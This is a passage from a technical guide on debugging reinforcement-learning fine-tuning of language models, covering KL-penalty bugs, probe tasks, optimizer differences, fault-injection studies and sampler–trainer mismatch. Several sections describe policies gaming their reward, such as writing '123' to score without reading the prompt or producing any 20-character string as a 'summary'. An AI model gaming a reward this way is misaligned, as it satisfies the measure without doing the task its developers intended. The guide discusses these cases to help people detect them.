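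Two tests on a single token would have been enough. With a score of 0.4 and dₜ = 0, the reward should be 0.4. With a score of 0, dₜ = 1 and β = 0.15, it should be −0.15. If the bug had the form suggested above, the first test would return −0.4 but the second would pass, so testing only the penalty would have missed the bug.

### A wrong ratio in TRL

A more recent error involved the ratio in TRL's GRPO code. When GRPO makes several updates on the same batch, the later updates use responses from an older version of the policy. The code can correct the KL term for this by multiplying each token's KL estimate by that token's probability ratio. *A Comedy of Estimators* cites earlier work showing that this weighting gives an unbiased gradient of the token-level KL.

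TRL also has an option to use one ratio for an entire response in the main objective. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that turning on this option also applied the single ratio to the KL correction, which should have kept one ratio per token. The loss went down and the reward curves looked normal. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the published specification of the DeepSeek-V3 language model.

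A test with two tokens shows the difference. If their ratios are 1.5 and 0.5 and their KL estimates are 0.02 and 0.20, the corrected sum is 1.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.13. Giving both tokens the average ratio of 1, which is how Bajaj describes the error, produces 0.22. Using the geometric mean, which Lambert gives as the usual definition of a response-level ratio, produces 0.19. The test needs unequal ratios because all three calculations agree when the ratios are equal, as at the first update. The denominator of each ratio should be the older policy's probability, because that policy produced the responses. Bajaj's formula uses the reference model's probability instead.

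The damage from this error may have been limited. Bajaj says that every run with the option had wrong KL gradients until the fix, but the error makes no difference if β is zero. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to zero for reproducing GSPO, the method that uses response-level ratios. Nobody knows how many runs used the option with a KL penalty, and Bajaj does not compare runs with and without the error.

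Bajaj also argues that no measurement during training could have revealed the problem without an outside specification, which seems right for the usual curves. A unit test would have found it, but only if the test's expected value came from the formula rather than the program's own output. PPO avoids this particular error because its KL penalty is part of the reward. But PPO programs also multiply arrays with one number per response by arrays with one number per token, and PyTorch often stretches the smaller array to fit without a warning.

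### How one framework organizes its tests

NVIDIA's reinforcement learning library, NeMo RL, is an example of how these checks can become routine. *Test NeMo RL* divides them into unit tests, the full set of which needs two GPUs, and functional tests, which are short training runs.

Unit tests can record measurements as well as pass or fail. One example test generates text and logs a quantity called "avg_prob_mult_error", whose name suggests the average factor by which two calculations of a token's probability differ. The ideal value is 1, and five runs of the same version of the code all gave 1.0000039. NVIDIA saves each result with the code version and GPU type. A gradual change from 1.000004 to 1.001 might stay within the tolerance of every test, but it would be visible in this history.

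A functional test ends by checking the run's measurements against thresholds. In NVIDIA's example, a supervised fine-tuning run passes if the training loss at step 9 is below 1,500, and the actual value is 817. This threshold catches a run that has broken down, but the test would still pass if the loss rose by 80%.

When a test starts to fail, a script uses bisection to find the change that caused the failure. It tests the version halfway between the last working version and the first failing one, then repeats this on the half that contains the change. Searching a thousand versions takes about ten runs. The same tool works on longer nightly training runs, with a fresh software environment for each version. If OpenAI had had a test for the sign of the reward, bisection would have identified the faulty reorganization.

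NVIDIA also offers a faster mode that reruns only the tests affected by an edit. The mode tracks changes in Python code but not in configuration files, which often contain settings such as β and the temperature. NVIDIA tells developers to rerun the relevant tests after editing those files.

### What unit tests cannot catch

A test is useful only if its expected value is correct. Someone who took the plus sign in the 2023 post literally would write a test that rejects correct code and accepts code with the same error. Calculating the expected value by hand from the definition offers some protection, as does having a second person write the test.

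Correct calculations also don't guarantee good scores or settings. A program can read a score from the right token even if the score is worthless. On one batch of comparisons, Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model agreed with the labelers 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. Both versions of Adam would pass a test against their own documentation, even though they train GPT-2 XL differently.

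Some errors appear only when several parts run together. OpenAI's 2019 code ran on eight GPUs and gave each process its own random seed so that their responses would differ. But it shuffled the dataset with the same seed in every process, which Huang and colleagues believe was a bug. A test on a single GPU can't detect this because it has no second process to compare. Similarly, a test that runs only the program that samples responses, or only the one that trains on them, can't detect differences between the two. Finding errors like these requires a complete training run, preferably on a task simple enough that we know what the result should be.

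## Small runs with a known answer, and matching a trusted implementation

A known-answer run is a short training run on a task with a known correct outcome, using the same sampling, scoring and update code as the real run. Once the code passes, we can compare it with an implementation known to work, on a task closer to the real one.

### Five probes, in order

Andy Jones's guide to debugging reinforcement learning popularized five tiny tasks called probe environments. An environment supplies observations and rewards. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, but the original probes use single numbers and small networks. Each probe tests one more part of the algorithm than the last, so the first failure shows where to look for the bug.

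| Probe | Correct result | Where to look if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One observation, one action, reward always 1 | Critic predicts 1 | Critic's loss |
| One action, reward equal to the observation (+1 or −1) | Critic predicts +1 and −1 | Path from the observation to the critic |
| One action, two steps, reward of 1 after the second | Critic predicts γ, then 1 | Discounting |
| One observation, two actions that pay +1 and −1 | Policy nearly always picks +1 | Advantages, policy loss or policy update |
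| Two observations, each with a different best action | Policy picks the best action for each | Batching, settings, or critic and policy together |

AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of a training library's documentation, has ready-made probe environments for PPO. Its example uses 1,000 training steps for each of the first two probes, 5,000 for the discounting probe and 3,000 for each of the others. The code for the simplest probe in AgileRL's *Probe Environments* includes the correct prediction, 1.0, so a script can check the result. ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, also has five PPO probes. arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, an unofficial study guide to the course, has students submit results from all five.

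The size of a wrong answer often helps identify the mistake. The constant-reward task ends after one step, so the prediction after that step should count as zero. If the code uses the critic's prediction V there instead, it trains the critic toward 1 + γV rather than 1. The critic then settles at 1/(1 − γ), the solution of V = 1 + γV, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 1, its prediction keeps rising. In the task where the reward equals the observation, a critic that never receives the observation will predict 0, the average of +1 and −1, and its mean squared error will stay at 1.

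The discounting probe needs a γ below 1, even though language model training nearly always uses 1. At γ = 1 both predictions should be 1, so a program that ignored γ would pass. At γ = 0.9 the predictions should be 0.9 and 1. GRPO has no critic, so only the last two probes apply to it.

To run the constant-reward probe on a language model, we can set β to 0 and give every response a score of 1. The critic should learn to predict 1 at every token. It is best to freeze the policy during this test, because whitening rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 however small they are. Once the critic is nearly right, whitening would magnify its remaining errors of perhaps 0.001, and the policy would keep changing even though no response is better than another.

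### Probes that use text

AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* describes four tasks for language models. In the simplest, the prompt is always "11", and the reward is +1 if the response contains the digit 3 and −1 if it doesn't. A policy can solve this without reading the prompt. In the next task, the prompt is 1, 2 or 3, and the correct answer is the next digit up, or 1 if the prompt is 3. In the third, the prompt is two digits, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 3, plus 1. For "23", the sum is 5, the remainder is 2 and the answer is 3.

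A policy that always outputs the same digit gets the one-digit task right a third of the time, for an average reward of −0.33. If a run stays at that level, the prompt may not be reaching the model properly, perhaps because the attention mask hides it. On the two-digit task, a policy that uses only one digit also scores −0.33, because the answer depends equally on the other one.

A policy can get the full reward on these tasks without reading the prompt by always writing "123", because the reward is positive if the correct digit appears anywhere in the response. Limiting responses to one token may not prevent this, since some vocabularies have a single token for "123". AgileRL's own scripts measure exact-match accuracy at some stages, which is stricter than the reward. If the reward is near +1 but exact-match accuracy is low, the policy has probably learned this shortcut. In that case the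 training loop works, but the run has not tested whether the policy uses the prompt.

The last task tests multi-turn conversations. The policy has to move along a line of four positions to a target, which it sees only at the start. Each intermediate step gives a reward of -0.1 and reaching the target gives 1, so the best total for the longest trip, three moves, is 0.8. A project that trains on single responses can skip this task. For the other tasks, AgileRL recommends short runs with frequent evaluation, and moving on only when accuracy is high and stable.

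### Counting full stops

ARENA's first language-model exercise rewards a policy for the number of full stops in its output. It uses no reward model, so inaccurate scores can't cause a failure. If training works, the text turns into rows of full stops, which is the correct result here but would be reward hacking in a real project.

The reward should follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose each response has 20 tokens and each token is a full stop with probability p. The expected count of full stops is 20p, and its slope with respect to the full stop's logit is 20p(1 − p). If p starts at 0.04, the count starts at 0.8 and the slope at 0.77. The slope reaches 5 when p is 0.5, then shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. So the count rises slowly, speeds up and levels off near 20. The reward can go higher if it counts characters, because GPT-2's vocabulary includes tokens made of several full stops.

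With the KL penalty on, we can calculate where the curve should level off. In the simplest version, the response is one token and a full stop earns a reward of 1. At the best policy, r − β × log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every token, since otherwise moving probability to a token with a higher value would raise the average. The log-odds of a full stop should therefore rise by 1/β. With β = 0.5, a starting probability of 4% should become 23.5%. With β = 0.2 it should become 86%, and with β = 0.1 almost 100%.

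If β is set to 0.5, a run that levels off at 86% has too weak a penalty, and one that levels off at 10% has a penalty twice as strong as intended. This calculation assumes a sampling temperature of 1 and no extra entropy term in the loss. In longer responses, each token affects the probabilities of the next, so the formula only roughly estimates the number of full stops.

The study guide suggests comparing runs with the KL penalty on and off, using the same starting model, prompts, seed, sampling settings, response length, batch size, number of updates and definitions of the logged quantities. If the definitions differ, two curves may differ only because the program computed them differently.

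### Flat, falling and erratic curves

A flat curve may mean that there was nothing to learn from. If the target token has a probability of 0.001, a batch of 512 one-token responses has about a 60% chance of containing no examples of it, in which case every reward in the batch is the same. A better target is one that the starting model already produces a few percent of the time.

If the rewards vary but the curve is still flat, the next check is whether the weights change after an update. If they do, the program that samples responses may still be using the old weights. The score may also be assigned to a position that the mask removes.

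A curve that falls steadily from the start suggests a sign error. Erratic curves are harder to interpret because some of the movement is sampling noise. When half the responses succeed, the average over a batch of 64 has a standard error of 0.06, so noise alone can easily produce values between 0.38 and 0.62. Larger swings suggest that the learning rate is too high for the task. If the curve rises smoothly after the learning rate is cut tenfold, the learning rate was probably the cause.

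The samples are worth reading as well. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from 20 characters, so the best possible score was 0, and a 50-character summary scored −30. Any string of 20 characters would get the maximum score, whether or not it summarized the post. A score near 0 is good evidence that the optimizer works, but it doesn't measure the quality of the summaries.

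PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends toy problems with known best returns because they reveal "any extreme bugs". "Extreme" seems about right, since a sign error will show up within a few batches, but a program that takes somewhat larger steps than intended may still solve every toy problem.

### Replaying OpenAI's data

OpenAI's introductory exercises in reinforcement learning check students' functions by comparing their outputs with those of a known-good implementation on random inputs. Doing the same with a whole training program is harder, because two correct programs will sample different responses and receive different rewards, so the models they train will become increasingly different.

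In 2023, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's original program. That program ran only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs, which only Amazon rented out. They then fed the recorded data into their own PyTorch version. This removed sampling and the reward model from the comparison, so any remaining difference had to come from the log-probabilities, the advantages, the losses or the weight updates.

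| After two epochs | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch, standard Adam | PyTorch, TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |

The approximate KL here is half the average squared change in a token's log-probability since the program sampled the batch. This is the k2 estimate, measured against π_old rather than the reference model. The approximate KL was six times too large in the first PyTorch version. The last column is the strongest evidence that the optimizer was responsible, because changing only the version of Adam brought the approximate KL within 1% of the original. The remaining difference in clipping is one token in 1,536.

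### Where the difference in Adam comes from

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. Both start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − b₁ᵗ and v by 1 − b₂ᵗ, where t counts the updates and b₁ and b₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999. With a learning rate α, PyTorch changes the weight by

α × [ m / (1 − b₁ᵗ) ] / [ √( v / (1 − b₂ᵗ) ) + ε ]

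in the direction that lowers the loss. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Multiplying the top and bottom by √(1 − b₂ᵗ) gives

α × [ √(1 − b₂ᵗ) / (1 − b₁ᵗ) ] × m / [ √v + ε√(1 − b₂ᵗ) ]

TensorFlow uses the same formula except that the last term is just ε. PyTorch therefore effectively multiplies ε by √(1 − b₂ᵗ), which is 0.032 at the first update, 0.10 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. The two versions eventually become almost the same, but by then the policy has already taken larger early steps under PyTorch.

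This matters more when the gradient is small. At the first update, for a gradient of size g, PyTorch's step is α × g/(g + ε) and TensorFlow's is α × g/(g + 31.6ε). If ε is 0.00001, a gradient of 0.001 gives a step of 0.99α in PyTorch and 0.76α in TensorFlow, so PyTorch's is 30% larger. A gradient of 0.00001 gives steps of 0.50α and 0.031α, so PyTorch's is 16 times as large.

This may also explain why the larger GPT-2 XL was affected more than GPT-2. If its gradients are spread over more weights and each one is smaller, more of them fall in the range where ε matters, though this is only a guess from the formulas. In one GPT-2 XL run with PyTorch's Adam, the KL from the reference model reached 17.5, even though the program was adjusting β during training to keep it near 6.

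Such a mismatch is easier to find if both programs save their intermediate results on the same batch. We can then compare, in order, the token IDs, log-probabilities, rewards, advantages, losses, gradients, and weights after one update. The first quantity that differs points to the faulty step. In this case, everything up to and including the gradients should have matched on the first update, leaving the optimizer as the only possible source of the difference.

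### What a matching curve is worth

With the TensorFlow-style Adam in place, Huang and colleagues got learning curves nearly identical to OpenAI's on tasks that rewarded positive or descriptive writing. To do so, they had to copy choices that a new project might make differently. For example, the 2019 program kept sampling to the full response length even after an end token, whereas OpenAI's later summarization code stopped at the end token. A correct program that did the same might therefore fail to match the 2019 curves. A matching program can also reproduce the original's mistakes, such as the identical shuffling on every GPU.

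They failed to reproduce the 2019 summarization results. One training run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31.21 an hour, about $3,000 in total. The reward went up, but the model did not learn to copy sentences from the article as OpenAI's had, so a rising reward was not enough to show that the two programs behaved the same way.

### Do larger models do better?

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tried to match a different result, OpenAI's 2020 finding that larger models produced better summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. They used a learning rate of 0.000003 for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO, while OpenAI had searched for a good rate separately at each stage. Using one rate throughout makes it harder to get a good result by trying many settings and keeping the best.

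Larger supervised models wrote summaries that shared more words with the human-written ones, larger reward models agreed with labelers more often, and larger PPO models won more comparisons against human-written summaries. GPT-3.5, the judge in these comparisons, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. Training was less reliable at the smallest size, where two PPO runs failed.

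A scaling check is useful because some errors, such as the difference in Adam, get worse as models grow. But it can't rule out all errors, because a mistake that lowered every model's result by five percentage points would leave the trend unchanged. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model released by OpenAI, but this may be because they were larger.

Matching a published number also requires the same data. The summaries in the reward model's training set came from 47 pairings of models or other sources, and those in the validation set came from 241. This makes the validation set harder, so reward models score lower on it. Someone who set aside part of the training data for validation would get a higher accuracy than the published one and might wrongly conclude that their reward model was better.

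### Planting faults to test the checks

Putting errors in on purpose shows how often a check catches them. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) did this with PPO on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum or moving a robot, but not on language models. They corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training program, for example by replacing an observation with the previous one, setting a reward to zero, or ending an episode too early. Each fault changed a single value, a fraction of the values, or all of them.

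They compared several checks:

- The gain threshold requires the average return to rise by a fixed amount during training. On the pendulum task, this was 500.
- The seed-spread check requires the final return to lie within three standard deviations of the mean of ten fault-free runs.
- The identical-weights check repeats a run with the same seed but without the fault, and requires the final weights to match byte for byte.
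- The episode record is a separate count of episodes, lengths and returns, kept at the environment and compared with the training program's log.
- The step ledger records every observation, action and reward on both sides and compares them step by step.

On the pendulum task, there were 21 faults and three seeds, which makes 63 runs in each column.

| Faulty runs caught, out of 63 | One value wrong | 1% of values wrong | Every value wrong |
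|---|---|---|---|
| Gain threshold | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| Seed spread | 0 | 4 | 38 |
| Episode record | 13 | 18 | 15 |
| Identical weights | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Step ledger | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The other tasks gave similar results. Unless every value was wrong, the gain threshold caught at most 10% of the faulty runs on any task, and the seed-spread check caught at most 21%. The step ledger caught all 585 faulty runs on the three tasks where Gou and Lu used it, with no false alarms in 81 other runs. It added a median of 3% to the training time on the pendulum task.

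The curve checks did badly because different seeds give quite different results even without a fault. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, one wrong value changed the final return by a median of 85, while the standard deviation between seeds was 146. The level of the curve can also be misleading. When a fault set every pendulum reward to zero, the logged return was 0, the best possible score on that task, but the policies' real returns were between −1,196 and −1,639. The gain threshold did catch these runs because their curves stayed at 0 instead of rising.

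However, most of the faults that the curve checks missed did little harm. Gou and Lu tested the final policies in a fault-free environment. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. Someone who only wants a working policy could reasonably accept many of these faults. They matter more when comparing two methods, because a fault in one program's rewards or log could be mistaken for a difference between the methods.

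### Using these checks on language models

The detection rates may be quite different for language models. The control tasks give a reward at every step, while a language model's response usually gets one score at the end, and Gou and Lu warn that their results may not hold for such sparse rewards. They also used only one training program and three seeds.

The idea of a step ledger is easier to apply here. A program can save each response's token IDs and score when they are produced, save them again just before the update, and compare the two records. This would catch a score attached to the wrong response, or a response cut short between the two saves. It would not have caught the difference in Adam, because both programs had the same data and the error came afterward. The ledger's perfect detection rate also follows partly from the test's design, since Gou and Lu planted faults that made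 the two records differ.

Comparing final weights is less practical. GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, so two runs with the same seed may not match even when nothing is wrong. Gou and Lu could use this check on one machine, but when the environment ran on a second computer, even a fault-free run ended with different weights, though the step ledger still worked.

Their study also includes a very simple known-answer test. An environment gives a reward of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second and so on up to 5, then ends, so every episode should have a length of 5 and a return of 15. In one mode of Gymnasium 1.3, a widely used library of environments, the log showed a length of 4 and a return of 14 for every episode after an environment's first. The missing 1 shows that the program had dropped the first reward. If every step had given the same reward, the total would not have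 shown which one was missing. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.4.

### Reproducing a fault in a smaller model

Some faults appear only in large models, where every attempt to reproduce them is expensive. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce such faults in reduced copies of mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The reduced copy keeps only the most-used expert from each group of similar experts and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

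Keeping 48 of the 128 experts in each layer of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced the number of processors needed from 16 to 8 and the compute per training step by 55%. Reducing the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 from 256 experts to 16 lowered the compute per step from 426.7 processor-hours to 12.8.

They then planted two faults in GRPO training on school mathematics problems. One reduced the numerical precision of a scaling factor used to compute the log-probabilities of sampled tokens. In both the full Qwen model and the copy, this shifted the gap between the log-probabilities from sampling and those from training, and the KL rose. The other skipped the policy's weight updates, and the reward stopped improving in both models.

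The precision fault is the more informative of the two, because skipping the updates should stop the reward from improving in almost any model. The precision fault affects the probability ratio, so the result may well carry over to PPO. Wang and colleagues counted a fault as reproduced if the measurements changed in the same direction and with a similar trend, even if the size of the change differed. A reduced model may therefore help test whether a suspected fault causes a certain symptom, but not predict how severe the symptom will be in the full model.

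The copy was also much weaker, with 48% accuracy on the mathematics problems against 93.5% for the original. Keeping 64 experts raised this to 86%. A simpler method that kept only the most-used experts also reproduced the precision fault, but a copy made by merging experts did not train stably. Anyone using a reduced model to look for an unknown fault should therefore also run it without the suspected fault, in case the reduction itself caused the problem.

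## When the sampling program and the training program disagree

Most large training systems sample responses with one program and compute gradients with another. Both programs load the same weights, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, a problem called training–inference mismatch. This mismatch matters for PPO because the probability ratio should use the probability each token had when the policy sampled it.

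The experiments in this section use GRPO or other algorithms without a critic, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Several use REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the response's reward or advantage, without clipping.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

A language model generates one token at a time. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang speed this up by working on many responses at once, but they don't compute gradients, so a training engine such as PyTorch's FSDP then processes all the tokens of the finished responses in parallel. When Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model into vLLM and FSDP, vLLM assigned some tokens a probability of 1 and FSDP assigned the same tokens 0.

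One cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2. Bfloat16 has much finer steps, but its next number above 1 is still 1.0078. The two engines use different kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU), which add numbers in different orders. Even a single kernel may change its order when the batch size changes.

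Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse because their routers make all-or-nothing choices, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and change the calculation. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared vLLM with a training engine at 6,000 positions in text from a small Qwen mixture-of-experts model. The engines chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers, and agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. Among the most likely next tokens, 9.9% had log-probabilities that differed by more than 0.5 between the engines. In a dense model, which has no experts to choose between, the figure was 0.003%.

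Routing doesn't explain the whole difference between the two models. At positions where both engines used the same experts, 4.5% of the log-probabilities still differed by more than 0.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that routing differences earlier in the text may have affected these later positions.

The sampler can also return the wrong probabilities, an error that more precise arithmetic would not fix. Yao and colleagues found that the version of vLLM they used could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, so they had to patch it.

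### The log-probability gap and the PPO ratio

Three probabilities of the same token are involved. Write q for the sampler's probability when it chose the token, p_old for the trainer's probability under the same weights, and p for the trainer's probability after some updates. Then

mismatch ratio k = p_old / q

update ratio ρ = p / p_old

The log-probability gap is log k, or log p_old − log q. The update ratio, p/p_old, is the ordinary PPO ratio. Multiplying it by k gives p/q, which compares the current policy with the one that produced the text.

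Suppose the sampler gave a chosen token a probability of 0.4, and the trainer gives it 0.01. The mismatch ratio is 0.025 and the gap in log probability is −3.69 before any update has happened. If the program recomputes the old probability with the trainer, the update ratio is 0.01/0.01 = 1. The test that the update ratio starts at 1 therefore passes despite the mismatch, because both probabilities come from the trainer.

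The sampler produces this token 40 times as often as the trainer's probabilities imply, so an unbiased correction should give it 1/40 of the usual weight. The table shows the gradient with respect to the token's log-probability at the first update, with ε = 0.2.

| What the program does | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses p / p_old and ignores the mismatch | 1 | −1 |
| Uses p / q as the PPO ratio | 0.025 | 0 |
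| Uses p / p_old and multiplies the result by k | 0.025 | −0.025 |

In the second row, clipping removes the gradient for the negative advantage because 0.025 is below 0.8. In *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, Li calls the second option "bypass" and the third "decoupled". Li describes the first option as a common implementation mistake and not a fault in PPO, whose formula is correct when the old probabilities are the sampler's.

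The disagreement can also distort PPO's KL penalty. Suppose a program takes the policy's log-probability from the sampler and the reference model's from the trainer. At the start of training dₜ should be 0, but for this token it would be 3.69. With β = 0.05, the program would deduct 0.18 from the reward even though the policy had not changed.

### A few tokens in LongCat-Next

In *LongCat-Next*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model on questions about images. Some tokens had probabilities above 0.4 under the sampler and as low as 0.01 under the trainer, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the same response differed by only about 0.001. The number of responses containing a token with a difference above 0.4 rose along with entropy and gradient size, and the reward eventually fell.

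The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. A mismatch between the two programs lets a nonsensical token into a response, and the text after it becomes unreliable too. If training then raises the probabilities of such tokens, the next batch contains more of them. The measurements rise together, which fits this account but doesn't show which change came first.

Two common corrections delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by k, up to a maximum such as 2. Masked importance sampling removes a token's gradient when k exceeds a limit. Neither seems well suited to this failure. Truncated sampling shrinks the bad token's gradient to 0.025 of its normal size, but the tokens after it keep nearly full weight if the engines agree about them. The usual mask wouldn't remove the bad token, because its k of 0.025 is below the limit.

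Averaging over the response would also hide the token. If the other 499 tokens in a response have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean of all 500 ratios is 0.993. Xiao and colleagues instead discard the whole response if |q − p_old| exceeds a threshold for any token. They also discard responses whose entropy is far above the batch average. Training became stable with these filters, but using both makes it harder to tell how much each contributed.

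### Reducing the gap with more precise numbers

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, treat the mismatch as a rounding problem. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with 10 bits for the digits after the leading one, compared with 7 in bfloat16, so its steps are eight times finer. Its range is much smaller, however, and small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this, programs usually multiply the loss by a large number, then divide the gradients by the same number. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with bfloat16.

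One training test used 1,460 mathematics problems that the model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A working algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. With bfloat16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another before its accuracy fell. With FP16 for both sampling and training, a simple policy-gradient method reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared.

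Training in bfloat16 also became stable when the sampler alone used 32-bit numbers, although sampling then took nearly three times as long. Since the training arithmetic had not changed, this is evidence that the gap between the two programs was causing the instability.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a more direct experiment with VeXact, a sampler built to use the trainer's model code and kernels with a fixed order of additions. Its log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, so replacing vLLM with VeXact removes the mismatch without changing the learning rate or the algorithm.

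| Model and algorithm | Training reward with vLLM | Training reward with VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts), REINFORCE | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Reached 0.753 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (dense), GRPO, old probabilities recomputed | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, and near zero after step 1,665 | About 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (dense), GRPO, sampler's probabilities used | Fell to about 0.4 | About 0.93 |

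In the REINFORCE experiment, the reward on separate validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM, while the VeXact run reached 0.534. The GRPO comparison gave the same overall result with two other seeds and with a small Llama model. These results are the strongest evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run.

The usual KL curves did not reveal the problem. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the KL between the old and current policies stayed close to the VeXact run's for 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. The trainer computed the probabilities for both policies, so this KL could not measure the gap between the trainer and the sampler.

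Using the sampler's probabilities in the PPO ratio did not prevent the fall either. The VeXact study suggests this is because the optimizer still improves the trainer's version of the policy, and some of those improvements do not carry over to the sampler. The same concern applies to deployment, since users normally receive text from an inference engine.

### Correcting each token or the whole response

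Importance weights are meant to compensate for the mismatch between the two programs, not remove it. A separate weight for each token is relatively stable, but it corrects only for how likely the sampler was to choose that token given the preceding text, not for how likely it was to produce that text. Multiplying the weights of all the tokens together corrects for both, but the result is much noisier.

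*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average log q − log p of 0.0008 per token with unmodified vLLM in bfloat16. That study trained a model to imitate another model, so its number may not apply to every PPO run. At that rate, the difference adds up to 0.04 over a 50-token summary and 6.4 over an 8,000-token solution. A typical solution of that length would have a weight of about e⁻⁶·⁴, or 0.0017. The average weight is still 1 in theory, so a few responses must have enormous weights. This problem should therefore be much smaller in RLHF on short answers than in training on long mathematical solutions.

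In Qi and colleagues' bfloat16 experiments, truncating each token's weight delayed the drop in accuracy but did not prevent it. Masking weights for whole responses did prevent it, but learning was slower and accuracy peaked at 95%, compared with 99% for FP16. In the VeXact experiments, the best correction combined truncated token weights with discarding responses whose total mismatch was too large. Its reward stayed close to that of the zero-mismatch run, without which it would have been hard to know where to set the thresholds.

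Yu and colleagues' GRPO experiments suggest treating large and small ratios differently. They cap each weight at 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p_old), which is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.23 for one at 0.9. The cap varies because the gap in log-odds has a similar spread at every probability, but the same gap changes the ratio much less for a likely token.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems, with three seeds each, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests.

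| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99% | 35.83% | 68.26% |
| FP16 | 31.02% | 36.07% | 68.53% |
| Token weights capped at a fixed value | 31.40% | 36.02% | 69.14% |
| Cap that depends on probability | 34.78% | 37.16% | 69.88% |

The first model clearly improved, but the improvements on the other two are only a little larger than the variation between seeds. Small weights turned out to be important, since average accuracy on the first model fell to 6.01% when Yu and colleagues also raised the smallest weights. That change would give the token in the worked example a weight of about 0.5 instead of 0.025.

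### Why small biases can add up

Marek and Ryabinin explain how even a modest mismatch can grow into a large problem. Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, and every response gets a reward of 1. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives it 0.6. Sampling A pushes its logit up by 0.5 and sampling B pushes it down by 0.5, so the average push is

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

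Training makes A more likely even though A is no better than B. The sampler then copies the new weights, and if it still gives A too high a probability, the next update makes A even more likely.

Subtracting an accurate prediction of the reward would stop this, because every advantage would be zero. GRPO's group average reduces the bias but leaves some at individual tokens. A perfect PPO critic would remove it on average, because its prediction would be right at every token. Marek and Ryabinin used REINFORCE, so their experiments do not show how much an imperfect critic would reduce the bias.

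They remove the bias by subtracting the average gradient that the sampler's probabilities would produce at each position. This worked as well as importance weighting or better when they stored the sampler's parameters with fewer bits. With the mildest of these reductions in precision, though, a 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 800 steps without correction and performed as well as it did with corrections.

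### Does the gap grow because of training?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch depends on the weights the model has reached during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a critic-free algorithm similar to GRPO. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the mismatch rose around step 300, just as validation accuracy fell. Reducing the learning rate to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch low.

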